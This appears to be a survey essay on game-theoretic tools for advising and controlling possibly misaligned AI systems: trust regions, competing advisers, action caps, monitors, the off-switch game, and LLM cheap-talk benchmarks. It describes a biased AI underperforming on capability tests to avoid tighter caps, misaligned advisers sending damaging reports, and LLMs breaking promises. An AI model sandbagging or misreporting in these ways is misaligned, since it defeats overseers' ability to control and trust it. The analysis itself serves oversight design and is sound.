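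The last column of the table shows that the hospital would do better to let this AI set the dose. With N messages, the hospital's loss is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3,

which is above b² whenever N is at least 2. So if the bias is small enough for advice to be of any use, handing over the decision is better still. That conclusion relies on the hospital knowing that the bias is constant and small. If the AI might be hostile, giving it control is much more dangerous.

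### An adviser that may be hostile

Dworczak and Smolin study a principal who knows only that the adviser is truthful with probability α. The principal also knows how accurate the adviser's information is, but can't verify any report. The best rule maximises

α × (payoff with a truthful adviser) + (1 − α) × (payoff with the most damaging reports).

They prove that the principal can do this with a *trust region*, a set of reported beliefs to take at face value. If the AI's report is inside the region, the principal combines it with their own information and acts as usual. If it is outside, they act as if the AI had reported the belief on the region's boundary that would serve them best if the actual report were true. With two states, the region is an interval around the prior, and the principal treats any report outside it as the nearest endpoint.

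For example, suppose half of patients have an infection. Infected patients need a dose of 1, the others need 0, and the hospital's loss is the squared error. An honest AI's estimate of the chance of infection is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. Dworczak and Smolin's formula for a uniform distribution gives a trusted interval that extends

(1 − √(1 + α − 2α²))/(2α)

on either side of 1/2. The table compares clipping with two simpler rules. The losses are what the hospital loses on top of its loss with an adviser it knows to be honest.

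| Probability α of honesty | Reports to take at face value | Extra loss if it ignores the AI | Extra loss if it believes every report | Extra loss with clipping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 45% to 55% | 0.083 | 0.233 | 0.081 |
| 0.75 | 36% to 64% | 0.083 | 0.146 | 0.067 |
| 0.9 | 24% to 76% | 0.083 | 0.058 | 0.036 |
| 0.99 | 8% to 92% | 0.083 | 0.006 | 0.005 |

At α = 0.75, believing everything is worse than ignoring the AI, but clipping is better than either.

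The clipping is surprisingly strict. At α = 0.9, the hospital should treat a report of 99 percent as if it were 76 percent, by Bayes' rule. The probability that the AI is honest and reports more than 76 percent is 0.9 × 0.24, or about 0.22, and the average chance of infection in those cases is 88 percent. A misaligned AI does the most damage by sending a high report whenever infection is less likely than not. The probability that the AI is misaligned and infection is less likely than not is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the average chance of infection in those cases is 25 percent. The average of 88 and 25 percent, weighted by these probabilities, is 76 percent.

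The hospital therefore only has to respond sensibly to each report, given the most damaging strategy a misaligned AI could use. It doesn't need to commit to the rule in advance. Dworczak and Smolin show that, if there are finitely many possible reports and finitely many possible values of the principal's own information, the principal is guaranteed the same payoff as if they had known that strategy from the start.

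The interval shifts towards beliefs where new information changes the action less, so it isn't always symmetric. If errors in treating infected patients become four times as harmful, the hospital's best dose at a belief of 50 percent is 0.8. Raising the belief to 76 percent raises the dose only to 0.93, while lowering it to 24 percent cuts the dose to 0.56. A false low report can now do more harm than a false high one, so the hospital should trust higher reports than before.

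Dworczak and Smolin suggest a similar rule for radiology. A hospital would use a model's intermediate cancer probabilities as reported, but treat a near-certain result as strong evidence that still needs confirmation from another test or a second reader. The qualitative advice seems more useful to me than the exact limits. The trusted interval nearly doubles in width between α = 0.75 and α = 0.9, and I doubt anyone can estimate α for a real system that precisely.

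### How likely honesty has to be

With two states, the hospital should ignore the AI if α is 1/2 or less, because a misaligned AI can then reverse its reports often enough to cancel out the honest ones. If α is above 1/2, it can't, and advice is valuable as long as every piece of information would help the hospital choose.

With more states, a much lower α can be enough. Suppose a patient has one of ten equally likely diseases and an honest AI always names the right one. If α is 0.2, a hospital that follows the AI's diagnosis is right at least 20 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent if it guesses.

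To make its reports worthless, a misaligned AI would have to keep the chance of each diagnosis the same whatever disease the patient has. When the patient has a given disease, the AI names it with probability at least α, so it would have to name that disease with probability at least α when the patient has any other disease too. This applies to all ten diagnoses, and their probabilities add up to 1, so the reports can be worthless only if α is at most 1/10.

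Dworczak and Smolin prove that, with N states, the lowest useful α is between 1/N and 1/2, depending on what the adviser can learn. In one example, where the adviser's possible beliefs form a ball around a central point, the lowest useful α is 1/2 however many states there are. So having many states doesn't guarantee that a mostly untrustworthy adviser will be useful. Even in the disease example, a diagnosis that may be wrong 80 percent of the time might help a doctor choose a cheap first test, but would rarely justify a risky treatment.

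If the principal has only two actions and no information of their own, the best rule is almost always to believe every report or none. Let G be the average gain from treating the patients whom the AI's information shows to be worth treating, and L the average loss from treating the others. Both are averages over all patients. Following the advice guarantees αG − (1 − α)L, while the hospital would get either 0 or G − L by itself. It should therefore trust the AI only if

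α > max(G, L)/(G + L).

In the original example, where treatment helps 40 of every 100 patients, G is 0.4 and L is 0.6 if the AI knows every outcome, so the threshold is 0.6. If the AI has only the scan, G is 0.2 and L is 0.4, and the threshold rises to 2/3.

A hospital that always follows the AI's advice is guaranteed α − 0.6 per patient, the same as if it gave the decision to an AI that is either aligned or opposed, so keeping the final say doesn't protect it. Clipping doesn't help either, because the only options are to treat or not to treat. Clipping can become useful again if a doctor has her own information about each patient, since the AI's report then affects only some of her decisions.

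### What the adviser should know about the principal

Dworczak and Smolin remark in passing that disclosing private information to the adviser would never be optimal for the principal. They don't prove this separately, but the reason is that a misaligned AI can use the extra information to choose more damaging lies. An honest AI reports its own findings either way, and the principal can combine those findings with the private information.

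We constructed an example with 300 patients, half of whom would benefit from treatment. The AI has a test that proves treatment would help 100 of them and harm another 100. The test is inconclusive for the rest, who are equally likely to be helped or harmed. The doctor has her own impression of each patient, which is right 80 percent of the time. She follows the AI's report when it gives a conclusive result and relies on her impression when it gives an inconclusive one. As before, treating a patient is worth 1 if it helps and −1 if it harms.

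| | AI doesn't know her impressions | AI knows her impressions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest AI | 130 | 130 |
| Misaligned AI | −100 | −130 |
| Average at α = 0.9 | 107 | 104 |

Whether or not it knows her impressions, a misaligned AI gets her to treat the 100 patients whom the test shows would be harmed, and not to treat the 100 who would benefit. The difference comes from the inconclusive cases. If the AI doesn't know her impressions, the worst it can do is cancel out her expertise, for a total of 0 in that group. If it knows them, it can report harm when her impression is good and benefit when her impression is bad. She then treats 50 patients, of whom only 10 benefit, for a total of −30. Without the AI she would get 90, so its advice is still worth having in both cases.

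This argument assumes that the AI can do its job without the doctor's information, but an AI might need a patient's history to interpret a scan or decide which test to run. The argument also assumes that the doctor combines the two sources perfectly, which people often fail to do. A hospital should therefore treat the remark as a reason to withhold information that the AI doesn't need for its analysis, such as the doctor's provisional diagnosis.

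### An adviser that commits to what it reveals

An AI may be able to commit to a reporting rule after all, because its developer can fix the model's weights before anyone uses it. The AI would then have the prosecutor's role in the courtroom example, where the judge gained nothing from the investigation. Yachbes and Tardos (2026) ask in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* how much a human can gain from such an adviser.

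In their model, the AI knows n yes-or-no facts, such as whether a patient has each of n conditions. The doctor guesses every fact and scores 1 for each correct guess. The AI wants as many "yes" guesses as possible, perhaps because each diagnosis brings in money, so it commits to whichever signal produces the most of them.

If the facts are independent, the doctor gains nothing, because the AI can exaggerate each one separately until the doctor is indifferent between guessing yes and no. Correlations between the facts can prevent this, because a message that supports "yes" on one fact may count against "yes" on another.

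Yachbes and Tardos give an example with six correlated facts. A doctor who guesses from the prior alone gets an average of 3.1 right. If the AI could exaggerate each fact separately, it would obtain 5.8 "yes" guesses, but the correlations limit it to 5. The doctor can gain that 0.8 difference, which raises the score to 3.9, an increase of about 26 percent.

They also prove that no set of facts can raise the doctor's score by more than half:

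1. For any fact, a correct guess and a "yes" guess can occur together only if the fact is true. The doctor's average score plus the AI's is therefore at most n + P, where P is the average number of true facts.
2. Let M be what the AI would get if it could exaggerate every fact separately. The doctor's score from the prior alone, R₀, equals n + P − M.
3. The AI can always get at least (M + P)/2. One way is to draw a second, imaginary patient from the same population and tell the doctor that the real patient is one of the two, without revealing which. The doctor is then willing to guess "yes" for anything that is true of either.
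4. Subtracting the AI's score from n + P leaves the doctor with at most (n + R₀)/2. Since R₀ is at least n/2, this is at most 3/2 of R₀.

The 3/2 is a ceiling on the human's gain, and the actual gain may be zero. The lowest ceiling that holds for all sets of facts is between 39/31 and 3/2, and its exact value is an open problem. The ceiling is much lower when the facts are nearly independent. For example, if every combination of facts is at least 95 percent as likely as it would be if the facts were independent, the doctor can gain at most 10 percent.

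### Several misaligned advisers

A single adviser with the wrong goals may therefore be of little use, even if it commits to a rule, but several advisers can be better. *Communication with Multiple Senders* (2025) credits Krishna and Morgan (2001) and Battaglini (2002) with extending cheap talk to several senders who have the same information. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies competing AIs that commit to a way of conversing before the user consults them.

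Their main condition is that the user's payoff u lies approximately in the *convex hull* of the AIs' payoffs U₁, …, Uₖ. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of those payoffs. For some weights wᵢ that are not negative and add up to 1, and some constant c, the sum

w₁U₁ + … + wₖUₖ + c

must be within ε of u for every action and every state. No single AI has to be close to aligned.

Collina and colleagues give the example of medical AIs that aim for good patient outcomes but also favour their sponsors' drugs. Suppose there are three AIs, each sponsored by the maker of a different drug, and each AI's payoff is the doctor's payoff plus 0.3 if she prescribes its sponsor's drug. The average of the three payoffs is the doctor's payoff plus 0.1, whichever of the three drugs she prescribes. Adding a constant doesn't affect choices, so the condition holds exactly.

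The condition is less robust than this suggests, because averaging doesn't remove a bias all the AIs share. If the doctor can also prescribe nothing, all three AIs are biased towards prescribing something. The average payoff is then 0.1 too high for every drug and correct for prescribing nothing, so the best constant leaves ε = 0.05.

When the condition holds, the user gets at least as much as with a perfectly aligned AI, minus 2ε, in every equilibrium. An equilibrium here means that no AI can do better by changing only its own way of conversing. Collina and colleagues prove this guarantee for two settings:

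- The user consults all the AIs, and a perfectly aligned AI could have led her to her best action.
- The user evaluates the AIs in advance and then consults only the best one.

To see why, suppose the condition holds exactly but the user is doing worse than she would with an aligned AI. If any one AI switched to behaving like an aligned one, her payoff would rise, and the outcome would be the same whichever AI switched. A weighted average of the AIs' payoffs equals hers plus a constant, so that average would rise too. At least one AI would therefore gain from switching, so the original situation wasn't an equilibrium.

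This is very different from the earlier example in which two AIs argued for and against treatment. There, giving each AI a weight of 0.1 on the hospital's payoff reduced what the hospital could get from 0.5 to 0. If v is the hospital's payoff from treating, the two AIs' payoffs are 1 + 0.1v and −1 + 0.1v. Their average, 0.1v, is proportional to the hospital's payoff, and Collina and colleagues' result allows for this rescaling. If both AIs saw both findings and could commit, the hospital would therefore get its best possible payoff of 2.25 in every equilibrium. The same would be true of any positive weight.

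The AIs must also respond to one another. In another of Collina and colleagues' examples, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer have payoffs that add up to the judge's. If each designs the signal that would be best if they were the judge's only adviser, the judge gets 5/3 instead of 2. So asking several AIs the same question is not enough if their developers ignore the competition.

The experiments support part of the theory. Collina and colleagues generated 100 AI evaluators by rewording a prompt, and tested how well weighted averages of their ratings matched a target. The best weighted average had a mean squared error about 52 percent lower than the best single evaluator's for 1,000 ethical scenarios, and about 71 percent lower for film ratings by real people. For the films, an unweighted average did worse than the best single evaluator. In small simulated markets with up to six AIs, the user's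 payoff in equilibrium was never below the theoretical guarantee.

The rating experiments measure average error, but the guarantee depends on the largest error across all actions and states. The average error can be low even if all the AIs share a bias in a few important cases. The theory also requires users to know how each AI behaves and to draw the right conclusions from what it reports. Collina and colleagues add that fixed weights make commitment a reasonable assumption for today's models, but that cheap talk may better describe agents that change over time.

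### How language models advise when their goals conflict

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, turned Crawford and Sobel's model into a test for language models. They told each language model the state (a number between 0 and 1), its bias b and the payoff rule, then asked it to send a message to the party who would act. They used five levels of bias, from 0 to 0.12, and 200 states for each combination of model, bias and prompt. Of the three basic prompts, one was neutral, one told the model to maximise its own payoff, and one told it that honesty was important. The full study covers eight models and 39,569 calls.

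They measured how much the messages revealed on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The table shows the averages for seven models. It omits Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format too often. We calculated the last two columns, which show the loss to the party who acts.

| Bias b | Messages in theory | Information revealed in theory | Information the models revealed | Loss in theory | Loss from believing a report of ω + b |
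| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.026 | 0.006 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.035 | 0.014 |

As the theory predicts, the models revealed less as the bias grew, but they always revealed far more than the theory allows. They typically reported the state plus their bias. A user who believes such a report takes exactly the action the model prefers, so the report isn't honest. But even that user loses less than someone who gets the vague advice in Crawford and Sobel's model, and a user who knows the bias can subtract it and lose almost nothing. Telling the models to maximise their payoff made hardly any difference.

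Some of the models could play the theoretical strategy. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many ranges it uses, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct range in 84 to 99 percent of messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65 to 80 percent. The four models without extended reasoning almost never did. The correct answers may reflect memory instead of calculation, since the formula is standard and probably appears in the training data. As a check, the experimenters gave the models an impossible number of ranges. Only Gemini 3.5 Flash regularly stated the correct ranges anyway, in 9 to 35 percent of its messages.

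The main limitation is that the models had nothing to gain from being vague. The study scored messages using a statistical procedure that learned how each model's reports related to the state and so corrected for a constant exaggeration. With this procedure as the receiver, a model that reveals everything loses only b², while one that reports ranges loses more. Telling the models the number of ranges increased their own losses in 29 of 32 cases. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that the results therefore don't show what the models would do if vagueness benefited them.

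Other tests are less encouraging. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* studies games in which language models publicly announce an action and can then privately choose a different one, and finds that leading models easily break their promises out of self-interest. *A benchmark for measuring honesty in AI systems* introduces MASK, a set of more than 1,000 scenarios that measures honesty separately from accuracy, and reports that larger models aren't necessarily more honest. Neither result shows how a model's honesty changes as its goals move further from the user's.

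Earlier experiments that did vary the conflict found a pattern similar to the one in the language-model benchmark. According to Hasani Balyani and colleagues, Cai and Wang (2006) found that people reveal less as preferences diverge, but still more than the theory predicts. Condorelli and Furlan (2024) simulated agents that learned to play Crawford and Sobel's game by trial and error, which also tended to reveal less as the bias grew. These agents are a closer match for an AI whose bias comes from its training than the benchmark's language models, whose bias was only described in a prompt.

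## Adding limits on action and changes of objective

A hospital that has handed a decision to an AI can choose what data the AI sees. It can also limit what the AI may do, as with the fixed treatment rates, or change the AI's objective by giving it a different reward. Limits or a new reward may work better than withholding data, depending on how the AI's objective differs from the hospital's.

### Choosing between data, limits and rewards

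Suppose the right dose θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the hospital's loss is the squared error, and the AI always wants to give 0.2 too much. With full data and a free choice, the AI causes a loss of 0.04. As before, withholding data would only make this worse. Forbidding doses above 0.8 cuts the loss to 0.029. If the hospital can change the AI's reward, it can do better still by deducting 0.4 points per unit of dose. The AI's payoff from dose a is then

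−(a − θ − 0.2)² − 0.4a = −(a − θ)² − 0.4θ − 0.04.

Only the first term depends on a, so the AI gives exactly the right dose.

Similar rewards can correct an AI that responds too weakly or too strongly to need. If the AI's preferred dose is 0.5θ, for example, a bonus of half the squared dose makes θ its best choice. But these rewards can't correct a negative target slope. The more a patient needs, the more strongly such an AI prefers the lower of any two doses, and a reward that depends only on the dose is the same for every patient. The best the hospital can do with such a reward is make the AI give everyone the same dose, which it could do without an AI. To do better, it would have to base the reward on need as well, perhaps by checking outcomes later. Bergemann and colleagues note that a designer who can measure both the action and the state exactly, and can set any reward, can get the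 best possible outcome.

An earlier example shows how the controls compare when the AI's preferred dose rises and then falls as the patient's need increases. Patients were equally likely to need 4, 6 or 8 mg, and the AI preferred to give them 4, 7 and 5 mg respectively.

| What the hospital does | Average loss |
| --- | --- |
| Gives full data and a free choice | 3.33 |
| Tells the AI only which patients need 4 mg | 1.33 |
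| Gives full data but allows only doses of 3⅓ and 6⅔ mg | 0.89 |
| Tells the AI only which patients need 4 mg, and allows only 4 and 7 mg | 0.67 |
| Gives full data, allows only 4 and 7 mg, and adds a bonus for 7 mg | 0.67 |

The bonus has to be worth between 3 and 9 points to an AI that loses one point per squared milligram of error. With a bonus in that range, the hospital doesn't need to withhold any information from the AI.

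*Persuasion Meets Delegation* (Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk, 2019) proves that, under fairly general conditions, restricting an agent's information and restricting its actions are equivalent problems. Each problem of one kind has a counterpart of the other kind, in which states and actions swap roles and the payoffs are different. When the payoffs are held fixed, the two controls can produce different results. For example, consider an agent that wants to match its action to a state between 0 and 1. If it learns only whether the state is above 1/3, it chooses the middle of the range, either 1/6 or 2/3. If it knows the state but may choose only 1/6 or 2/3, it picks the nearer one, so it switches at 5/12 instead of 1/3. Which control is better depends on where the principal wants the agent to switch.

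Withholding data is most useful when the AI's other goal depends on a fact that it doesn't need for its work and can't infer, such as patients' insurance in the earlier example. A limit on the number of treatments, or a reward for each one, would not have changed how that AI ranked patients. But unlike withholding data, a limit on actions still works if the AI knows everything.

### A cap for an AI with an uncertain bias

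In practice, the hospital probably won't know the size of the bias. Bergemann and colleagues study an AI that wants to give θ + b, where b is at least 0. The AI knows b and θ, but the principal has only a probability distribution for b. They call its mean, b̄, *mean alignment* (so a lower number means better alignment) and use its variance, σ², to measure *interpretability*. A smaller variance means greater interpretability, because the principal is more certain about the bias.

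If the AI can choose freely, the expected loss is the average of b², which equals b̄² + σ². Now suppose the principal imposes a cap A. The AI gives θ + b to patients who need less than A − b, and A to everyone else. Raising the cap slightly changes the dose only for the second group. Adding up the effects on those patients, the loss changes at the rate

b² − (1 − A)².

The average of this over b is zero at the best cap,

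A = 1 − √(b̄² + σ²).

This requires every possible b to be no larger than the resulting cap. Under that condition, Bergemann and colleagues show that the minimum loss is

(b̄² + σ²) − ⅔(b̄² + σ²)^(3/2) − ⅔E[b³],

where E[b³] is the average of b³. They also prove that a single cap does at least as well as any menu of permitted doses from which the AI chooses by reporting its bias. The principal would like to cap a more biased AI more tightly, but that AI could get the looser cap by claiming to be less biased.

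For example, suppose b is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4. Then b̄ = 0.2, σ² = 0.04, and their formula gives a cap of 1 − √0.08, or about 0.717. Since 0.4 is below this, the condition holds. E[b³] is 0.032, so the minimum loss is

0.08 − 0.0151 − 0.0213 = 0.0436.

The cap adds 0.0075 to the principal's loss if the AI is unbiased, but cuts the loss from 0.16 to 0.080 if the AI is biased.

We can compare this with the principal's other options:

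| What the principal does | Expected loss |
| --- | --- |
| Gives everyone 0.5, without the AI | 0.083 |
| Lets the AI choose freely | 0.080 |
| Caps the dose at 0.717 | 0.044 |
| Changes the reward to offset the average bias of 0.2 | 0.040 |
| Finds out which AI it has, then sets the best cap for it | 0.037 |
| Offsets the average bias and allows only doses from 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.029 |
| Finds out which AI it has and offsets its bias exactly | 0 |

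Without the cap, this AI is hardly worth using. Limits also work well with rewards, because the reward removes the average bias and the limits contain the bias that remains.

Full disclosure is still optimal, for any cap and any distribution of b. Let m be the AI's average estimate of θ. Apart from a constant, the principal's payoff is m² − b² while the AI's preferred dose is below the cap, and 2Am − A² once the cap binds. This payoff is convex in m because both parts are convex and the slope jumps up where they meet, so the earlier argument about convex payoffs applies.

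### Better alignment and better understanding

Bergemann and colleagues describe mean alignment and interpretability as "substitutes in the instrument, but complements in value". The instrument is the cap, which depends only on b̄² + σ², so an AI with a known bias of about 0.283 gets the same cap as one whose bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4.

Two quantities are "complements in value" if improving either one makes improving the other more valuable. In the table, the bias is either known exactly or equally likely to be 0.1 above or below its mean.

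| Mean bias | Loss if uncertain | Loss if known | Value of certainty with a cap | Value of certainty without a cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.0549 | 0.0540 | 0.0009 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.0154 | 0.0087 | 0.0068 | 0.01 |

With the best cap for each AI, certainty is worth about seven times as much for the less biased AI as for the more biased one. The less biased AI has a looser cap, so its bias affects more of its decisions. Without a cap, certainty is worth the same for both.

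More surprisingly, greater interpretability in this sense can raise the loss. If b is 0.35 for certain, the minimum loss is 0.065, but if b is equally likely to be 0.15 or 0.55, the minimum loss falls to 0.062. This happens because the cap limits the damage from a high bias, while a low bias leaves the AI useful. So in one of Bergemann and colleagues' examples, a designer who can use a cap should choose a training method with a lower mean bias (0.28 instead of 0.31), even though its standard deviation is nearly twice as large.

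I don't think this is an argument against research that looks inside AI models. The comparison is between training methods that produce AIs with different possible biases. Inspecting an existing AI doesn't change its bias, and a principal who learns more about it can always keep the old cap. In the example where b is 0 or 0.4, the table of options shows that finding out which AI is in use lowers the principal's loss from 0.044 to 0.037 with caps alone, and from 0.029 to 0 if the principal can also change the reward.

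A principal might instead test how capable an AI is before deciding what to allow. In another of Bergemann and colleagues' examples, an AI can pretend to be less capable than it is, but not more capable. If more capable AIs are less biased, the principal wants to give them looser caps. No AI then gains by hiding its ability, and the principal does as well as if it knew each AI's capability. If more capable AIs are more biased, the principal wants to give them tighter caps, but those AIs could avoid the tighter caps by underperforming on the tests. Testing then gives the principal no advantage over setting a single cap for all AIs.

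### Who changes the objective

A principal who can't diagnose an AI's bias may leave the diagnosis to a monitor, possibly another AI. Bergemann and colleagues assume that the monitor can see the AI's bias but not the right action, and that it has a known bias w of its own. If the monitor can choose the AI's reward, it makes the AI give θ + w, which is what the monitor wants. The table shows the principal's loss when w is 0.1.

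| Monitor's power | Loss if the AI is unbiased | Loss if the AI's bias is 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve or reject the AI | 0 | 0.09 |
| Set limits on its actions | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Choose its reward | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If the chance that the AI is biased is below about 9 percent, the principal should let the monitor only approve or reject. If the chance is between 9 and 12 percent, the principal should let the monitor set limits, and above 12 percent, the principal should let the monitor choose the reward.

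In theory, the principal can do even better and get the AI to choose exactly θ. Bergemann and colleagues construct a list of rewards that makes the monitor want to report the AI's bias truthfully, as long as the monitor's own bias is within a known bound. A false report would tempt the AI to take an extreme action in some states, and the monitor would lose more from this than it would gain from moving the AI's action toward its own preference.

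This relies on a monitor that makes no honest mistakes. Suppose the extreme high action is 1.8, which is far enough away to deter a monitor whose bias is at most 0.1. If the monitor underestimates the AI's bias by 0.05, the AI chooses 1.8 in 5 percent of cases, and the principal's loss is about 0.036. If the reward only offset the estimated bias, without the temptation, the loss from the same mistake would be 0.0025.

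### An aligned AI that asks less often

Limits on action can also require the AI to ask first. Information affects an AI's willingness to ask even when there is no misalignment, so that willingness is not necessarily a sign of alignment.

In the original 2017 off-switch game, an AI can act, switch itself off, or let a human decide. If the AI shares the human's payoff and the human is rational and knows everything the AI knows, the AI never does better by bypassing her. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) keeps the shared payoff but lets each side know things that the other doesn't.

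In one of their examples, an AI has written code to delete files on a human's computer. The code is type A or type B, and the operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. All six combinations are equally likely. The AI sees only the type of code, and the human sees only the version. The table shows their shared payoff if the code runs. If it doesn't, they get 0.

| Version | Code A | Code B |
| --- | --- | --- |
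| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose first that the human can see only whether the version starts with 1 or 2. The AI should always ask. The human approves on version 2.0 and otherwise refuses, because the average payoff on the other versions is negative. The human and the AI then get an average payoff of (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

Now suppose she can see the full version number. If the AI still always asked, she would refuse on 1.0 and approve on 1.1 and 2.0, for an average of 7/6. But they can do better if the AI runs code A without asking and asks only about code B. This gives

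(1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3.

The better-informed human can't tell code A from code B, so she would let code A run on 1.1 anyway. Running it without asking therefore changes the result only on 1.0, where it gains 1. When she saw only the first digit, she would have refused on both versions, so bypassing her would have gained 1 on version 1.0 and lost 2 on version 1.1.

Giving the AI less information can also make it ask less. The longer version of *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) has an example in which an AI offers to fix a programmer's bugs. Its fixes always help a novice, but they help an expert only if there are many bugs. If the AI can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it asks the programmer when there are few or some, which is two thirds of cases. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few, which is one third of cases. The average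 payoff falls from 11/6 to 5/3.

Garber and colleagues prove that better information for either side never lowers the shared payoff if both sides play optimally. It can lower the payoff if the human ignores what the AI's decision to ask reveals. They also show that letting the AI send a limited set of messages can make it ask less, but that an AI able to report everything it sees can always leave the decision to the human without lowering the payoff. In the file example, the AI would only need to say which type of code it had written. The human could then approve everything except the two harmful combinations, for an average payoff of 5/3.

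If an AI asks less often after a hospital upgrades its own records, the hospital therefore shouldn't conclude that the AI has become less aligned. The hospital might still require the AI to ask every time, in case the AI doesn't share its goals. In the file example with the full version number, that rule lowers the payoff by 1/6 if the AI is aligned. Garber and colleagues leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

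### Better choices but weaker learning

Changing an AI's objective during training can also change what the AI comes to believe. We showed earlier that a higher alignment weight can't make a principal worse off when the AI acts on given data, but that proof assumed the AI's beliefs were fixed.

Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, test a common way of building preferences into a classifier. If missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, engineers often train the system with a loss function that gives pneumonia cases 99 times the weight. The alternative is to train it with an ordinary loss function and adjust its predictions afterwards. With two possible diagnoses, a system that thinks the chance of pneumonia is q should then report

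99q/(99q + 1 − q)

and flag the patient if this is above 1/2, or equivalently if q is above 1 percent.

With perfect learning, both methods would lead to the same decisions, but the weights also change how much the system gains from learning. At q = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the formula gives 97.7, 99 and 99.6 percent, so learning more about a patient hardly changes the system's output. Suppose the system first gives everyone a chance of 0.5, then learns to split them into two equal groups with chances of 0.3 and 0.7. By our calculation, this reduces the ordinary loss by 12 percent but the weighted loss by only 6 percent. Multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't help, because engineers would normally offset that by having the system learn in smaller steps.

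Autor and colleagues compared the two methods on chest X-rays and on standard sets of everyday images, with five training runs for each comparison. They judged both methods by the weighted loss, which only one method used in training. "Utility" here means the value of the final classifications, calculated with the same weights.

| Condition or object with extra weight | Reduction in weighted loss from adjusting afterwards | Gain in utility |
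| --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumonia | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Collapsed lung | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| Enlarged heart | 4.5% | 0% |
| Lung infiltration | 1.4% | 0% |
| Cats | 27.3% | 0.1% |
| Maple trees | 15.4% | 0.9% |

Adjusting afterwards gave a lower average loss in every case, but the effect on decisions was often small. The 27 percent improvement for cats, for example, was in a system that was already almost always right. The adjustment is essential, because ordinary training without it did significantly worse than weighted training.

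The results seem more secure to me than the explanation. As Autor and colleagues acknowledge, the weights can strengthen the incentive to learn when probabilities are extreme. If the system starts by giving every patient a 1 percent chance and learns to separate those at 0.5 percent from those at 1.5 percent, the weighted loss falls by 5 percent and the ordinary loss by 2 percent. Pneumonia made up just 0.3 percent of the training cases, so the two-diagnosis account may not fully explain why weighting did worse there. The real task had more than two classes, and the extra weight on pneumonia also reduced the relative reward for telling the other classes apart.

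A hospital that uses a classifier like this should train it to estimate probabilities accurately, and then apply the hospital's own trade-offs to those estimates. This is harder with an AI agent that chooses its own actions, because the hospital may never see a separate probability to adjust.
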